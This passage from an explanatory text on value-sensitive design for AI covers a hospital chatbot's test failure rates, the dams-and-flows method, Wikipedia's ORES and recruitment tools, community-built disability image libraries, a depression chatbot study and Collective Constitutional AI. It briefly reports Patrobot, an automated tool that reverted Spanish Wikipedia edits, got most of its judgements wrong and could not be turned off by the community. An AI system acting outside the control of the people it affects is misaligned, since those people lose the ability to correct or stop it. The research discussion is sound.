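A tester can check the requirement by running 300 independent tests. If the chatbot broke the norm in 1 per cent of cases, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of passing them all. Passing all 300 is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent for records like those tested. But a hospital that produces 500 introductions a day could still have nearly five failures among them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 tests.

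A requirement to use the patient's preferred wording covers only part of what dignity involves. An introduction might meet it and still describe her only as a set of tasks for the nurses, while mentioning the jobs and families of other patients. Another team might decide that dignity requires every patient to approve their own introduction. Cociancig and Heuer found that most technical investigations of AI involve translating values into design requirements, but that few follow a structured method. They recommend checking the result by showing people mock-ups or by comparing the design with existing systems.

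Friedman and colleagues encourage teams to design rules and institutions along with the technology. When one software company built a system for its staff to share knowledge, the team considered both anonymous posting and whether contributions should count in annual appraisals. The hospital could let patients read and correct their introductions and make a named staff member responsible for the corrections.

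### Settling a tension with dams and flows

The interviews show a tension between safety and dignity. Nurses need to know at once that a patient cannot hear an alarm, but some patients fear that staff who read about a disability first will notice nothing else. Friedman and colleagues advise treating such tensions as constraints on the design, not as choices between two values.

Value dams and flows is a tool for narrowing the options. The team first drops the dams, which are options that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to. From the remaining options, it favours the flows, which are those that many people find appealing. The threshold for a dam is an open research question, and projects so far have used about 7 to 10 per cent of stakeholders.

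Suppose that the hospital surveys 100 members of staff and 100 disabled patients about four options.

| Option | Strongly object | Find it appealing |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with the diagnosis | 31 (15.5%) | 104 (52%) |
| Leave out the disability unless staff ask | 24 (12%) | 70 (35%) |
| State what staff should do, in wording agreed with the patient | 6 (3%) | 148 (74%) |
| Add a link to the hospital's disability guidance | 2 (1%) | 30 (15%) |

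With a threshold of 10 per cent, the first two options are dams. The link survives but attracts little interest. The third option is the flow, so the deaf man's introduction might begin: "Face Mr Lane when you speak, because he lip-reads. He will not hear an alarm." This tells nurses what they need to know without beginning with a diagnosis.

The result depends on who answers the survey. Suppose that 30 of the 31 people who strongly object to beginning with the diagnosis are patients, and that 80 of the 104 who like it are staff. If the hospital had surveyed 180 staff and 20 patients with the same opinions, about 74 per cent of respondents would have liked the option and only about 4 per cent would have strongly objected, so it would no longer be a dam. If 70 of the 148 people who like the third option are staff, about 71 per cent of respondents in the second survey would have liked that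 option, and beginning with the diagnosis would have won.

The tool protects a minority only if the minority makes up enough of the sample. The hospital could apply the threshold to staff and patients separately, which would restore the dam, since 30 per cent of the patients object. But with 20 patients in the survey, any two of them could then veto an option. A team should fix the groups and the threshold before it sees the answers. Otherwise, it could choose the ones that produce the result it wants.

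### What machine learning changes

In conventional software, a programmer can write a rule that prints a patient's preferred wording, and the program will follow it until somebody changes the code. A language model learns how to describe people, so no line of its code controls whether it describes them with dignity. The hospital can filter out the phrase "wheelchair-bound", but not every condescending sentence. It can also add instructions to the system prompt or train the model further on introductions that patients have approved. None of these measures guarantees respectful wording, so the team has to state its requirements as acceptable failure rates and check them by testing samples of output.

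If the team keeps rewriting the prompt until the chatbot passes the same 300 tests, the prompt may work for those records and few others. The team needs fresh records for the final test.

The chatbot's behaviour can also change after release. The supplier may replace the model, the hospital may start treating different patients, and the words that disabled people prefer may change. Cociancig and Heuer report researchers' concerns that the usual interviews and surveys don't account for systems that personalise their output or change with new data. They also report a call for more work on how stakeholders' values change after a system's release. The hospital should repeat the 300 tests, with new records, after every update. If an update raised the failure rate to 2 per cent, the tests would have a 99.8 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure. The hospital should also repeat some interviews,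 because the tests cannot show whether patients have come to dislike the agreed wording.

Stakeholders also have trouble judging technical options they don't understand. A nurse can say which of two introductions is better, but not which of two training procedures would produce it. Bodong Chen and Haiyi Zhu, who applied VSD to software that analyses students' learning, concede that it is hard to match a wide range of values to the many choices algorithm developers make. Specialists will therefore make many of these choices, even in a project that consults stakeholders well.

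### What published projects have done

Literature reviews show that few projects follow the whole method. In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) found 113 VSD papers from 1996 to 2016. Of these, 63 only analysed values, 22 contributed individual techniques and 11 proposed extensions of the approach. The other 17 developed a technology with all three kinds of investigation, for purposes ranging from managing browser cookies to helping blind people exercise.

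Even among those 17 projects, only four reported going back to an earlier investigation after a later one, and only three described a specific or reproducible way of identifying stakeholders. Seven recognised that values might conflict, but the only structured, reproducible method any of them proposed for handling such conflicts was dams and flows. In 11 projects, the designers relied mostly on their own background knowledge to link values to known technical features.

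Only seven of the 17 reported demographic data about their participants. The other ten give readers no such data to check whether underrepresented groups took part. The hospital's second survey shows why this matters, since 20 patients among 200 respondents would have changed the decision.

Conference papers have little room to describe three rounds of redesign, so a team may have done more than it reported. These counts therefore measure what other researchers can check or repeat, and may understate what the designers did.

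Cociancig and Heuer reviewed applications of VSD to AI published up to 2024. They kept 37 of the 474 studies they started with. Of these, 34 included conceptual work and 21 used all three investigations. Only one study reported repeating any phase of the design. Several others tested and refined prototypes, but the number is low even if those count as repetition. Only one study mentioned generative AI, so the review provides little evidence about whether VSD works for language models that portray people.

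Cociancig and Heuer's newer review found a larger share of complete projects than Winkler and Spiekermann's (21 of 37, against 17 of 113), but this does not show that practice has improved, because the reviews selected papers differently. Cociancig and Heuer excluded 155 papers for applying no VSD investigation, as well as projects that had altered the method, while Winkler and Spiekermann's 113 papers included general discussions of values and techniques. Cociancig and Heuer report that a 2023 review by Anne Gerdes and Tove Faber Frandsen, covering almost three decades of VSD, found that researchers often neglected technical investigations. They did not find this in the AI studies they reviewed, though descriptions of the technical work were often vague.

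Autonomy appeared in 17 of the 37 AI studies they reviewed, and privacy in 15. None included universal usability, the value on VSD's list that most directly concerns disabled users. Researchers in these studies also did not adapt their procedure to the kind of system, although a drone and a program that writes about people raise different problems.

The reviews describe how teams worked, so none of these figures shows whether VSD leads to better products. Testing that would require giving similar teams the same task, having some of them use VSD, and comparing the products and their effects on people. Winkler and Spiekermann call for examples of good practice that researchers have evaluated for long-term effects.

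### Ranking values without an ethical theory

In 2011 Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that VSD risks deriving what designers ought to do from what people happen to value, an error that philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. For example, a survey can establish that most staff and patients have no objection to "wheelchair-bound", but not whether the phrase is acceptable. Dams and flows has the same weakness. If a tenth of the staff strongly object to letting patients correct their introductions because it takes time, the technique removes that option as readily as it would remove one that humiliates patients. Fraser's tests would distinguish the objection about time from the objection about humiliation, because they require a reason connected to equal participation.

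Value-sensitive design has no built-in moral theory. Batya Friedman and David Hendry defend this in their 2019 book, arguing that moral debate is itself "rife with disagreement". They regard it as a strength because each project can choose a theory that fits. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, used care ethics, which emphasises people's dependence on one another, as the basis for her work on healthcare robots.

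Cociancig and Heuer found that two of the 37 AI studies derived their values from an explicit theory. They think the only practical effect of using a theory is to replace VSD's list of values with another list and an account of how to rank them, but many critics want such a ranking. Cociancig and Heuer would let researchers choose the theory and have them state it openly. This helps readers challenge the choice, but it doesn't stop a team from picking the theory that favours its product.

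For her dissertation, *Bridging ethics and technology design*, Bednar (2023) ran an experiment in Vienna to examine whether ethical theories change the ideas designers come up with. She had master's students in information systems plan three products. Twelve students worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a talking teddy bear and 35, mostly in pairs, on a platform for seeing doctors online. They first drew up a technology roadmap, a five-year plan of the product's features and the technical capabilities it would need.

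The students then analysed the same product from three ethical perspectives. For utilitarianism, they listed the benefits and harms of its widespread use. For virtue ethics, they considered how it might affect people's character. For deontology, the ethics of duty, they named personal principles that they would want to be universal laws and asked whether the product supported them. Bednar and her assistants classified 2,119 ideas from the exercise.

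In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) report that the roadmaps focused on technical and economic values, while the ethical analyses added individual and social ones and identified possible harms to various stakeholders. Utilitarianism produced many ideas about a wide range of values, virtue ethics added character traits, and deontology confirmed important values, especially social ones. They also report more original ideas, such as the value of human contact.

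The comparison favoured the ethical analyses in several ways. Students were asked for values in these analyses, but about features, technical capabilities and competitors in the roadmap. They did the roadmap first and then three ethical analyses, when they knew the product better. No group spent the same time on a second roadmap or on a general discussion of who might get hurt. The study is therefore better evidence that people think of more values when asked about them than that they need ethical theories to do so. The students also had to imagine the interests of couriers, children and patients.

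More worryingly, when Bednar asked the students whether they would invest in the product, they remained optimistic and largely ignored the critical arguments they had just written down. She attributes this to a bias in favour of innovation. For the courier app and the teddy bear, the students had also suggested improvements, so they may have been judging the improved product instead. Bednar noticed this and separated the suggestions from the investment decision for the medical platform. Even so, the hospital's team could list many harms to disabled patients and then buy the chatbot unchanged.

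### Who chooses the stakeholders, and who has power

Manders-Huits complained that VSD gives little guidance on identifying stakeholders, and the reviews support her complaint. Cociancig and Heuer illustrate their recommendations with a plan for a psychotherapy chatbot, in which the research team identifies the stakeholders at an internal workshop, then interviews users and holds focus groups with other stakeholders, such as psychotherapists. If nobody at the hospital's workshop thought of patients who communicate with a letter board, the later interviews would probably leave them out too.

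Defenders of VSD can point to several safeguards against overlooking stakeholders, although designers still decide whom to invite. Researchers have developed a toolkit of tokens for identifying stakeholders, and they can search public forums for any they have missed. Friedman and colleagues also want designers to describe their backgrounds. They quote a project on the Rwanda tribunal whose researchers stated their professions, nationalities and independence from the Rwandan government. These measures make omissions easier for outsiders to notice.

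A stakeholder may also take part without having any influence. Friedman and Hendry concede that how best to account for power in VSD "remains an open question", as Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021) report in *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*. Designers may also lack power over the technology they build on. For example, Apple rather than app developers decided how to protect iPhone users' privacy in 2017, when it stopped apps from reading the network addresses of connected devices because some apps had used them to work out where people were. The change protected users' privacy but also disabled apps that needed the addresses to provide network services.

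Jacobs and colleagues conclude that developers in this position can hardly apply VSD meaningfully. The hospital would face similar limits. It could write the chatbot's system prompt, but it could not choose the text or the raters that shaped the underlying model, and the supplier might withdraw the version that had passed the tests. Jacobs and colleagues suggest choosing the platform with values in mind and involving regulators where one company dominates. They also note that a platform's owner could use VSD, and that its decisions would affect every product built on the platform. If the hospital ran an openly available model on its own computers, the model would at least not change without the hospital's consent.

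Sasha Costanza-Chock's design justice gives power a more central place than VSD does. It examines how design distributes risks, harms and benefits among groups, and it aims to sustain, heal and empower communities. In *Ethics and Values in Design*, Donia and Shaw (2021) compare it with VSD and 16 other approaches. They classify design justice's moral commitments as strong and VSD's as weak, because VSD offers values for consideration without requiring particular ones. They also think VSD assumes that designers have much freedom to act on the values they identify. Costanza-Chock, by contrast, places designers within the wider system of domination that they are trying to change.

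The difference could affect the hospital's first decision. A VSD team would probably ask how the chatbot should describe disabled patients. A team committed to design justice might first ask who benefits from having a chatbot, and whether spending the money on sign-language interpreters would help patients more. VSD allows those questions too, since it covers institutions as well as technology, but it doesn't require a team to raise them.

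A strong commitment to a community does not settle disagreements within it. Deaf patients would still disagree about whether their deafness should be mentioned first. VSD's weaker commitments may also make it easier to use in organisations whose staff have different political views. Design justice also relies on designers' ability to bring about change. Donia and Shaw found that none of the 18 approaches treated designers as having little freedom, although companies often restrict what they can do. If the hospital's board has already signed a contract for the chatbot, the designers may have no chance to argue for interpreters instead.

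## Case reports from design projects with affected communities

Published accounts of design projects describe what happened when researchers asked real communities what they valued. These communities have their own rules and disputes, and sometimes good reasons to distrust researchers. The last example left out these difficulties by assuming that an invented hospital's patients and staff would answer every survey the team needed.

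### Recruiting newcomers on Wikipedia

Volunteers who edit Wikipedia can join WikiProjects, groups that improve articles on a topic such as medicine or military history. There were once about 2,157 of these groups, but only 506 were active in July 2017. *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that recommends newcomers for the groups' organisers to invite. The paper adapts value-sensitive design to algorithms in five steps. Designers study the stakeholders, build prototypes, agree with the community on how to run a trial, deploy and refine the tool, and evaluate it. The evaluation covers accuracy, whether stakeholders accept the tool, and its effects on the community.

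The stakeholders were newcomers, organisers and Wikipedia as a whole. The team posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 WikiProjects, and 59 members of 17 groups replied. The team relied on earlier research for newcomers' views, so the people with the least standing on Wikipedia had no direct say at this stage. Their interests still influenced the main design choices.

| Concern | Whose concern | Design choice |
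|---|---|---|
| Automatic invitations would feel like spam | Organisers | The tool recommends people, and an organiser decides whom to invite |
| Wikipedia loses too many beginners, though organisers prefer experienced recruits | Newcomers and Wikipedia as a whole | Separate rankings for beginners (5 to 99 edits) and experienced newcomers (100 to 999 edits) |
| Recruits should care about the topic | Organisers | Two algorithms compare a person's past edits with the topic |
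| People also join groups because of personal ties | Newcomers, according to earlier research | Two algorithms look for contact with members or work on the same articles |
| A list of names is not enough to judge a candidate | Organisers | Each recommendation comes with the person's editing record and a reason |

The team ruled out full automation because some stakeholders strongly objected to it. GroupLens, the research group behind the tool, explains in its project summary that this decision applied dams and flows.

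Organisers' feedback also changed the tool during the six-month trial. The first batch of recommendations included people whom Wikipedia had blocked or warned for vandalism, so the team added a filter. The team also rewrote the explanations, which organisers had found unhelpful, and withdrew two algorithms whose logic confused some organisers. It later restored one of the two.

Sixteen organisers used the tool, received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. They invited beginners and experienced newcomers at nearly the same rate. They invited 47 per cent of the people recommended by the simplest algorithm, which counts recent edits on the topic, and 22 per cent of those recommended for their contact with members. Zhu and colleagues treat these choices as a measure of accuracy. But earlier research had found that newcomers with personal ties also do well, so the organisers may have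 chosen the people they expected to succeed rather than those who would have contributed most.

The team then compared how many edits each newcomer made on the group's topic in the week before and the week after the recommendation or message. Such edits usually fall steeply. Among experienced newcomers, they fell by 62 per cent for suitable newcomers whom nobody contacted, but by only 19 per cent for those whom an organiser invited. Among beginners, they fell by about 80 per cent with or without an invitation.

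The paper acknowledges a weakness in the result for experienced newcomers: organisers chose whom to invite, and they may have chosen the keenest people. If that fully explained the result, the people they passed over should have had a fall of roughly 80 per cent, worse than the group that nobody contacted. The actual fall was 67 per cent, but the margin of error includes 80, so the trial cannot rule this explanation out.

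The researchers also sent a standard invitation to a random selection of suitable newcomers, and it had no detectable effect. This resembles the automated system that the organisers had rejected, so the trial came close to testing a decision that resulted from consulting them. The comparison favours the organisers' view but does not prove it, because the organisers chose whom to invite, most rewrote the standard message, and some went on to help the people they had invited.

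The project's designers made sure the recommendations included beginners, and organisers invited them, but the beginners' editing did not increase. One beginner replied that they couldn't find the group's page. The paper does not report results by gender or region, so it offers no evidence about other groups underrepresented among Wikipedia's editors.

### Shared values and conflicts around ORES

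In *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) applied the first step of the same method to a system already in use, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES). This machine-learning service, launched in 2015, predicts whether an edit to Wikipedia is damaging and how good an article is. Developers build its scores into other tools, such as one that highlights suspicious edits for human reviewers.

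The team interviewed 16 people. Seven were editors, and the rest were volunteer developers, outside researchers, and staff and an intern who had worked on ORES or used it at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia. The interviewees shared five values. They wanted ORES and the tools built on it to reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, leave final decisions to humans, support people's different ways of working, encourage positive engagement with diverse groups of editors, and help establish which people and algorithms the community can trust.

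Smith and colleagues were surprised to find no obvious conflict between the groups they interviewed. The choice of participants may explain this. Even the least active of the seven editors had made about 300 edits, enough to count as an experienced newcomer in the recruitment trial. People whose first edit had just been removed might have felt differently about how much work the system saves reviewers. The team admits that newcomers were hard to recruit.

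The values conflicted because tools that undo bad edits within seconds save work but can drive away well-meaning beginners. One developer suggested leaving harmless mistakes in place for longer, since a formatting error left for a day does little damage.

Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES, wanted other people to experiment with it freely. One developer used it to build Patrobot, a program that undid any edit on Spanish Wikipedia that ORES rated as more likely to be vandalism than not. At that setting, about three-quarters of the judgements were wrong. Patrobot ran for weeks, and the community had no way to turn it off.

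A third conflict was between accuracy and fairness. Halfaker decided that ORES should not use an editor's past warnings, which he called "rap sheets". He estimated that this nearly doubled the number of edits reviewers had to check. ORES still used whether an editor had registered and how experienced they were, so Smith and colleagues warn that it could learn to disadvantage newcomers as a group.

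The last conflict was about who controls the system. Participants wanted a wide range of editors to be involved, but few people have the skills to build or adjust such a system. Halfaker worried about his own influence and said he wanted less power "in the hands of people who look like me". He was working on a way for editors to audit ORES.

The project produced 25 recommendations, such as letting newcomers see that an algorithm undid their edit and how to appeal to a human, but no new version of ORES. Editors who read a draft on a Wikipedia forum agreed with the five values. Halfaker was an interviewee as well as an author, and had co-written the paper on the recruitment tool. His colleagues kept him out of the analysis and did not let him write the results, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. Interviews also cannot show whether ORES's scores led reviewers to treat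 newcomers unfairly, but a separate causal study of flagged edits addresses that question.

### Disability organisations and their image libraries

Unlike the Wikipedia tools, which judge people's edits, image generators portray people. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month project in which Microsoft researchers worked with a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, a Kenyan organisation for people of short stature and a US organisation for people with dwarfism. Microsoft chose these disabilities because its own tests had found that image generators portrayed them especially badly. It paid the organisations, and each appointed a project lead who worked three days a week.

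Each lead picked about ten pictures that represented the community well and explained why. The lead then arranged the most important themes as a magazine, with a cover and feature pages, and discussed them with other members. The researchers chose this exercise over asking what "good" representation meant in the abstract because a trial of that question among colleagues had produced vague answers about independence and diversity.

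The priorities differed even between the two organisations for people with dwarfism. The American one emphasised family, friendship and celebration, while the Kenyan one emphasised education and showed people of short stature in leading positions. They also preferred different names, "people with dwarfism" in the United States and "people of short stature" in Kenya. For the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, a picture of a Braille device had to be accurate and show someone's hands on the device, preferably in a classroom or among other people.

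At a workshop in Nairobi, 16 people with vision impairments, all living in the city, also disagreed about whether to include pictures of rural life. Some feared the pictures would reinforce stereotypes, but omitting them would have left rural members of the community, none of whom attended, unrepresented. The project lead decided to consult rural members and unexpectedly met many blind farmers on his visits, so he added farming to the library.

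The American lead had to choose between aspirational and accurate pictures. People of average height often stare at people with dwarfism, and a generator could show a world where nobody does. She said she would still feel "validated" if some pictures included the staring, because it was part of her community's history and had not ended. A more equal picture could hide the inequality that remains, as with the extra women doctors.

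Each organisation then collected a library of about 400 pictures. The researchers suggested five themes with four sub-themes each and about 20 pictures per sub-theme, so that no theme would dominate a model trained on the pictures. In practice, graduation needed few pictures, while work needed more because it covered many occupations. The American lead also had to represent about 400 types of dwarfism. For each picture, the leads wrote why it was a good portrayal and marked up to five important people, animals or objects.

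Finally, the leads rated about 300 pictures per community from three AI image generators on a scale from 1 to 5. In their comments, they identified problems that an outsider would probably miss. One picture showed a teacher of short stature standing on a stool at a blackboard. The Kenyan lead rated it as bad because the woman looked like a child in uniform and the stool was unsafe. She explained that people of short stature use a folding stool with a second step.

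These ratings cannot show how often the generators demean disabled people, because the researchers first removed clearly offensive pictures to spare the leads. The leads were very satisfied with how the libraries represented their communities, scoring them 4 out of 5, but they were judging their own work. The libraries specify good portrayal in detail, but Thieme and colleagues did not use them to change a model, so there is no evidence that a generator trained on them would portray people better. The researchers leave changing a model, and developing automated tests based on the ratings, to future work.

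### A chatbot for people who have lived with depression

*AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Yoo, Rodriguez and Shi, 2025) examines how a chatbot treats its users. The team interviewed 17 US adults with a clinical diagnosis of depression, only two of whom were men. All had used AI chatbots before, so the study missed people who would never discuss their mental health with one.

In interviews of about an hour, participants tried Zenny, a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The tasks, such as setting small goals or explaining depression to a friend, came from earlier research on how people manage the illness. The team left out emergencies and did not release Zenny for everyday use because of the risks.

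From the conversations and interviews, Yoo and colleagues identified five values and connected each to possible harms and recommendations.

| Value | Possible harm | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Informational support | Advice that is wrong or ignores the user's circumstances | Warn of errors and ask follow-up questions |
| Emotional support | Dependence on the chatbot and greater isolation | Encourage contact with other people |
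| Personalisation | Users reveal sensitive information to get better advice | Let users control what the service stores |
| Privacy | The chatbot infers more than users realise | Explain what it infers and let users opt out |
| Crisis management | Someone relies on the chatbot in an emergency | State its limits, direct users to help and provide public oversight |

Some of these harms had already happened to participants. ChatGPT had given a participant with borderline personality disorder the false statistic that about 80 per cent of people with the disorder die by suicide. She suspected that the figure was for attempts, not deaths. Zenny advised a participant with fibromyalgia, which causes chronic pain, to stay active, although the illness made that difficult.

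Participants were mostly enthusiastic about Zenny, and one described it as like "having a peer support person in your pocket". The researchers were more worried and predicted other harms, particularly that people might withdraw from friends and family, but an hour-long interview cannot show whether that happens.

The values also conflict. Participants wanted advice that suited them, which requires giving the chatbot a lot of personal information, but they feared what companies might do with it. Some protected themselves by asking for "depression coping skills" without saying that they were depressed. Yoo and colleagues doubt that this works, since a model might infer the illness from the questions. The recommendations include directing users in crisis to a helpline, but one participant already found it "super annoying" when a search about mental health brought up a message asking whether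 she needed help.

Participants rarely mentioned biased answers, a harm that experts on such chatbots often emphasise. This is understandable, because users see only their own conversations. Detecting this harm still takes a first-person audit, which compares the answers that different users get.

The paper also proposes a checklist to help designers and researchers apply its recommendations. The team did not build a second version of Zenny that followed these recommendations, so nobody knows whether that version would give better advice or whether people with depression would prefer it.

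### Who held power

Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, adapt Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizens' involvement in government to describe participation as a ladder with three rungs, each dependent on the one below. People must first understand what they are joining, then be free to agree or refuse, and finally be able to shape the result.

Wikipedia's organisers reached the top rung of participation in one respect, because they signed up for the tool and decided whom to invite, but the newcomers it ranked had not signed up. Spanish Wikipedia's editors could not even stop Patrobot. The disability organisations chose the pictures, themes and descriptions, but Microsoft set the target of 400 pictures, decided which generated images were too offensive to show, and was not obliged to change any product. People with depression could skip a task or end the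 interview, but the researchers turned their answers into recommendations.

According to Thieme and colleagues, a 2023 review of participation in AI design by Fernando Delgado and others found that most projects only consulted people, for example by asking once about their preferences or about the user interface. The review also found that projects increasingly let professionals who know a community stand in for its members. Ajmani and colleagues mention another review, by Corbett and others, in which many projects tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them.

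Leaving decisions to a community's organisation also gives some members more power than others. The American organisation discussed its themes only with board members and committee chairs. Its director of inclusion and its LGBTQ group did not take part. An advocacy organisation has ways of settling disputes that a random group of disabled people would lack, and its leaders know whom to ask. But a member who disagrees with the board may have no more influence over the library than before.

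Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) argue in *Provocation* that even a community that participates fully may gain little, and they illustrate this with an invented case. Thuy, an activist in Vietnam, labels photographs of cultural objects so that a company's image generator will portray her culture accurately. The company pays her once and then charges for the improved product, which Thuy's neighbours may be unable to afford. Textbook publishers can now generate convincing pictures of Vietnam and no longer need to pay Vietnamese people for advice. Better pictures also make it easier to impersonate people or spread falsehoods about them.

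Dalal and colleagues argue, citing media scholars, that visibility alone does not improve a group's material circumstances. This is a serious objection to a common justification for such projects. The company might claim, for example, that everyone benefits when millions of people see accurate pictures of Vietnam. But the objection does not show that participants usually lose. Thuy's case combines the researchers' experiences with speculation, and accurate pictures might still have value for people who never earn anything from them. The researchers want participation to continue on better terms.

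Suggested remedies include crediting contributors as authors, licensing data so that communities receive royalties whenever others use it, and having communities own the technology. Te Hiku Media, a Māori nonprofit, for example, built its own system for transcribing the Māori language. It licenses data only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values and pass any benefits back to Māori people.

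Ownership can conflict with the aim of having as many developers as possible use the data. Microsoft's contracts asked the disability organisations to release their libraries openly, for greater reach. Without restrictions, a company could use the pictures to improve a commercial product without paying, or somebody could use them to make more convincing insults. A strict licence would reduce both risks, but it might discourage developers whose models portray disabled people badly from using them.

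Under these proposals, organisers should accept a community's conclusion that a project would do more harm than good. This is the closest the proposals come to a veto. Dalal and colleagues give the example of queer researchers who noticed that voice-cloning software imitated gay speakers poorly. They decided not to improve it, because better imitations could help people mock gay speakers or put them under surveillance. Their decision applied only to their own project, and a company with other recordings could still go ahead. A community has more leverage when the developer needs its data. Any veto also requires a decision about who may use it, since a board could block a project that most members want.

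### What these reports can establish

Case reports are good evidence of feasibility. Three organisations with different members and ways of working assembled libraries that developers could use for training or testing. The time required is also fairly clear, so a company planning a similar project can budget for it. Each lead worked three days a week for three months, or about 39 working days, and members spent additional time posing for pictures or attending workshops.

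The reports also show how particular remarks led to particular design decisions. A human sends each invitation because the organisers disliked automatic messages, and a section of an image library resulted from a meeting with blind farmers. An experiment that compared only finished products would not show where such decisions came from.

These case reports are poor evidence of effects. Only the recruitment project had a comparison group, and it compared newcomers who received different messages, not tools built with and without consultation. A team unfamiliar with VSD might also have left the invitations to organisers. Each project's designers also wrote the report on it, and they had reasons to see the project as a success. Participants may hesitate to criticise researchers who have paid them or listened to them sympathetically. Teams are also less likely to publish accounts of projects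 that collapsed.

The image libraries would allow a fairer test. A developer could train one copy of an image generator on a community's 400 pictures and another on 400 pictures of the same community that the developer's own staff chose. Community members who had not worked on the library could then compare the generated images without knowing which copy had produced them.

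## Controlled comparisons of models trained on different people's values

Researchers can train copies of a language model on different people's values, keep everything else the same, and compare what the copies write. Most papers on these experiments do not mention value-sensitive design, but the experiments test its central claim, that the values designers build into a technology affect what it does. They can also show whether consulting other people would have produced a different model, which case reports leave open.

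### How pooling hides a minority

Suppose that a developer wants a model to describe the new year festival of a minority, group N. Answer A presents the festival as a colourful curiosity, and answer B explains what it means to the people who celebrate it. Group M supplies 80 per cent of the raters and prefers A 70 per cent of the time. Group N supplies the other 20 per cent and prefers A 10 per cent of the time. If the developer pools the ratings, the share in favour of A is

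0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

The usual formula connecting reward scores to raters' choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, then puts A above B by

ln(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 0.32.

A wins, and the score is the same as if 58 per cent of each group had preferred it.

Training can amplify this modest lead until the model almost always writes A. The best trade-off between reward and the penalty for departing from the original model, again weighted by β, multiplies the original odds of writing A rather than B by e^(0.32/β). If the original model wrote both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model writes A about 96 per cent of the time. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

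The developer could give the two groups equal weight instead. Support for A is then (0.7 + 0.1) / 2 = 40 per cent, so B wins.

Both rules have drawbacks. When every rater counts equally, an answer wins if just over 62.5 per cent of M's ratings favour it, even if N unanimously opposes it and however much the matter means to N. When the groups count equally, one rater from N has as much influence as four from M, and the model gives an answer that most raters rejected. The result also depends on how the developer divides raters into groups. Splitting M into two groups with the same opinions would make A and B tie, while splitting N that way instead would reduce support for A to 30 per cent.

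A developer can avoid choosing between these rules by training a separate reward model for each group, or one conditional reward model that takes the group as an extra input. A would score 0.85 higher than B for users from M, and B would score 2.20 higher than A for users from N, so each group would get the answer it prefers. This suits matters that concern only the user, such as how formal an answer should be, but it works badly for portrayals. When somebody from M asks about N's festival, they get A, and the people portrayed have no influence on the answer. The developer could instead use the preferences of the group portrayed, whoever is asking. This adopts the self-definition standard and again raises the question of who speaks for the group.

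Pluralistic alignment means training models to reflect the values of several groups rather than one average. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it. An Overton model, named after the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable, presents several reasonable answers together. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributional model gives answers in the same proportions as a population would. If 58 per cent of people preferred a description that treats a festival as a curiosity, the model would give that description 58 per cent of the time. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), many researchers have measured how far models diverge from people's values, but few have tried to train a model to match their distribution. One exception is a 2024 method by Feng and others, in which several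 models imitate different communities and another model combines their answers.

### Constitutions written with the public

In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write down a set of principles, called a constitution, and an AI system judges which of two answers fits them better. Those judgements replace some of the human ratings in preference training. The public can help write a constitution, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can also understand and debate it more easily than the choices of crowdworkers.

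In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained one model on Anthropic's constitution and another on a constitution drawn from the views of 1,002 US adults. Both models had the same pretraining text, helpfulness ratings, number of training steps and random seeds. Anthropic has since replaced models of that generation, but the study remains one of the best-controlled tests of how public input affects a model.

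The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for large discussions. After removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant proposals, the team had 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and the team ranked the statements by

consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2).

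A statement supported by 90 per cent of each group scores 0.81. One supported by 95 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other scores 0.38. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until it had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off at about 0.72.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers the objection, because a large group cannot impose a statement that the smaller one rejects. But the smaller group cannot get its own statements adopted either. If M and N were the two opinion groups, a rule requiring answer A would score 0.07 and a rule requiring B would score 0.27. The constitution would include neither, and the model's description of the festival would depend on its earlier training. In the actual vote, the formula excluded both a statement that put the common good above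 individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

The formula also protects only groups that vote differently on many questions. If 90 per cent of each opinion group supported a statement, it would pass easily, even if most of the remaining tenth were disabled people. Nobody can check whether this happened to racial groups, because the survey company's tools did not record race. Huang and colleagues also chose not to analyse votes by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for any group. They had also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

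About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and included a principle that answers should be accessible to people with disabilities. It had no equivalent to Anthropic's four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or poorer countries. Those people had no say in the American vote, which is an example of what Fraser calls misframing.

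The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the model trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories tested on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the accessibility principle may explain it. But that principle concerns how the model treats disabled users, and only Anthropic's constitution explicitly told the model to avoid stereotypes. Another possible explanation is that the public constitution's repeated calls for objectivity made the model more likely to say that a question gave too little information, which is the right answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions. The team did not test individual principles. It also trained only one model on each constitution, so the comparison does not show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

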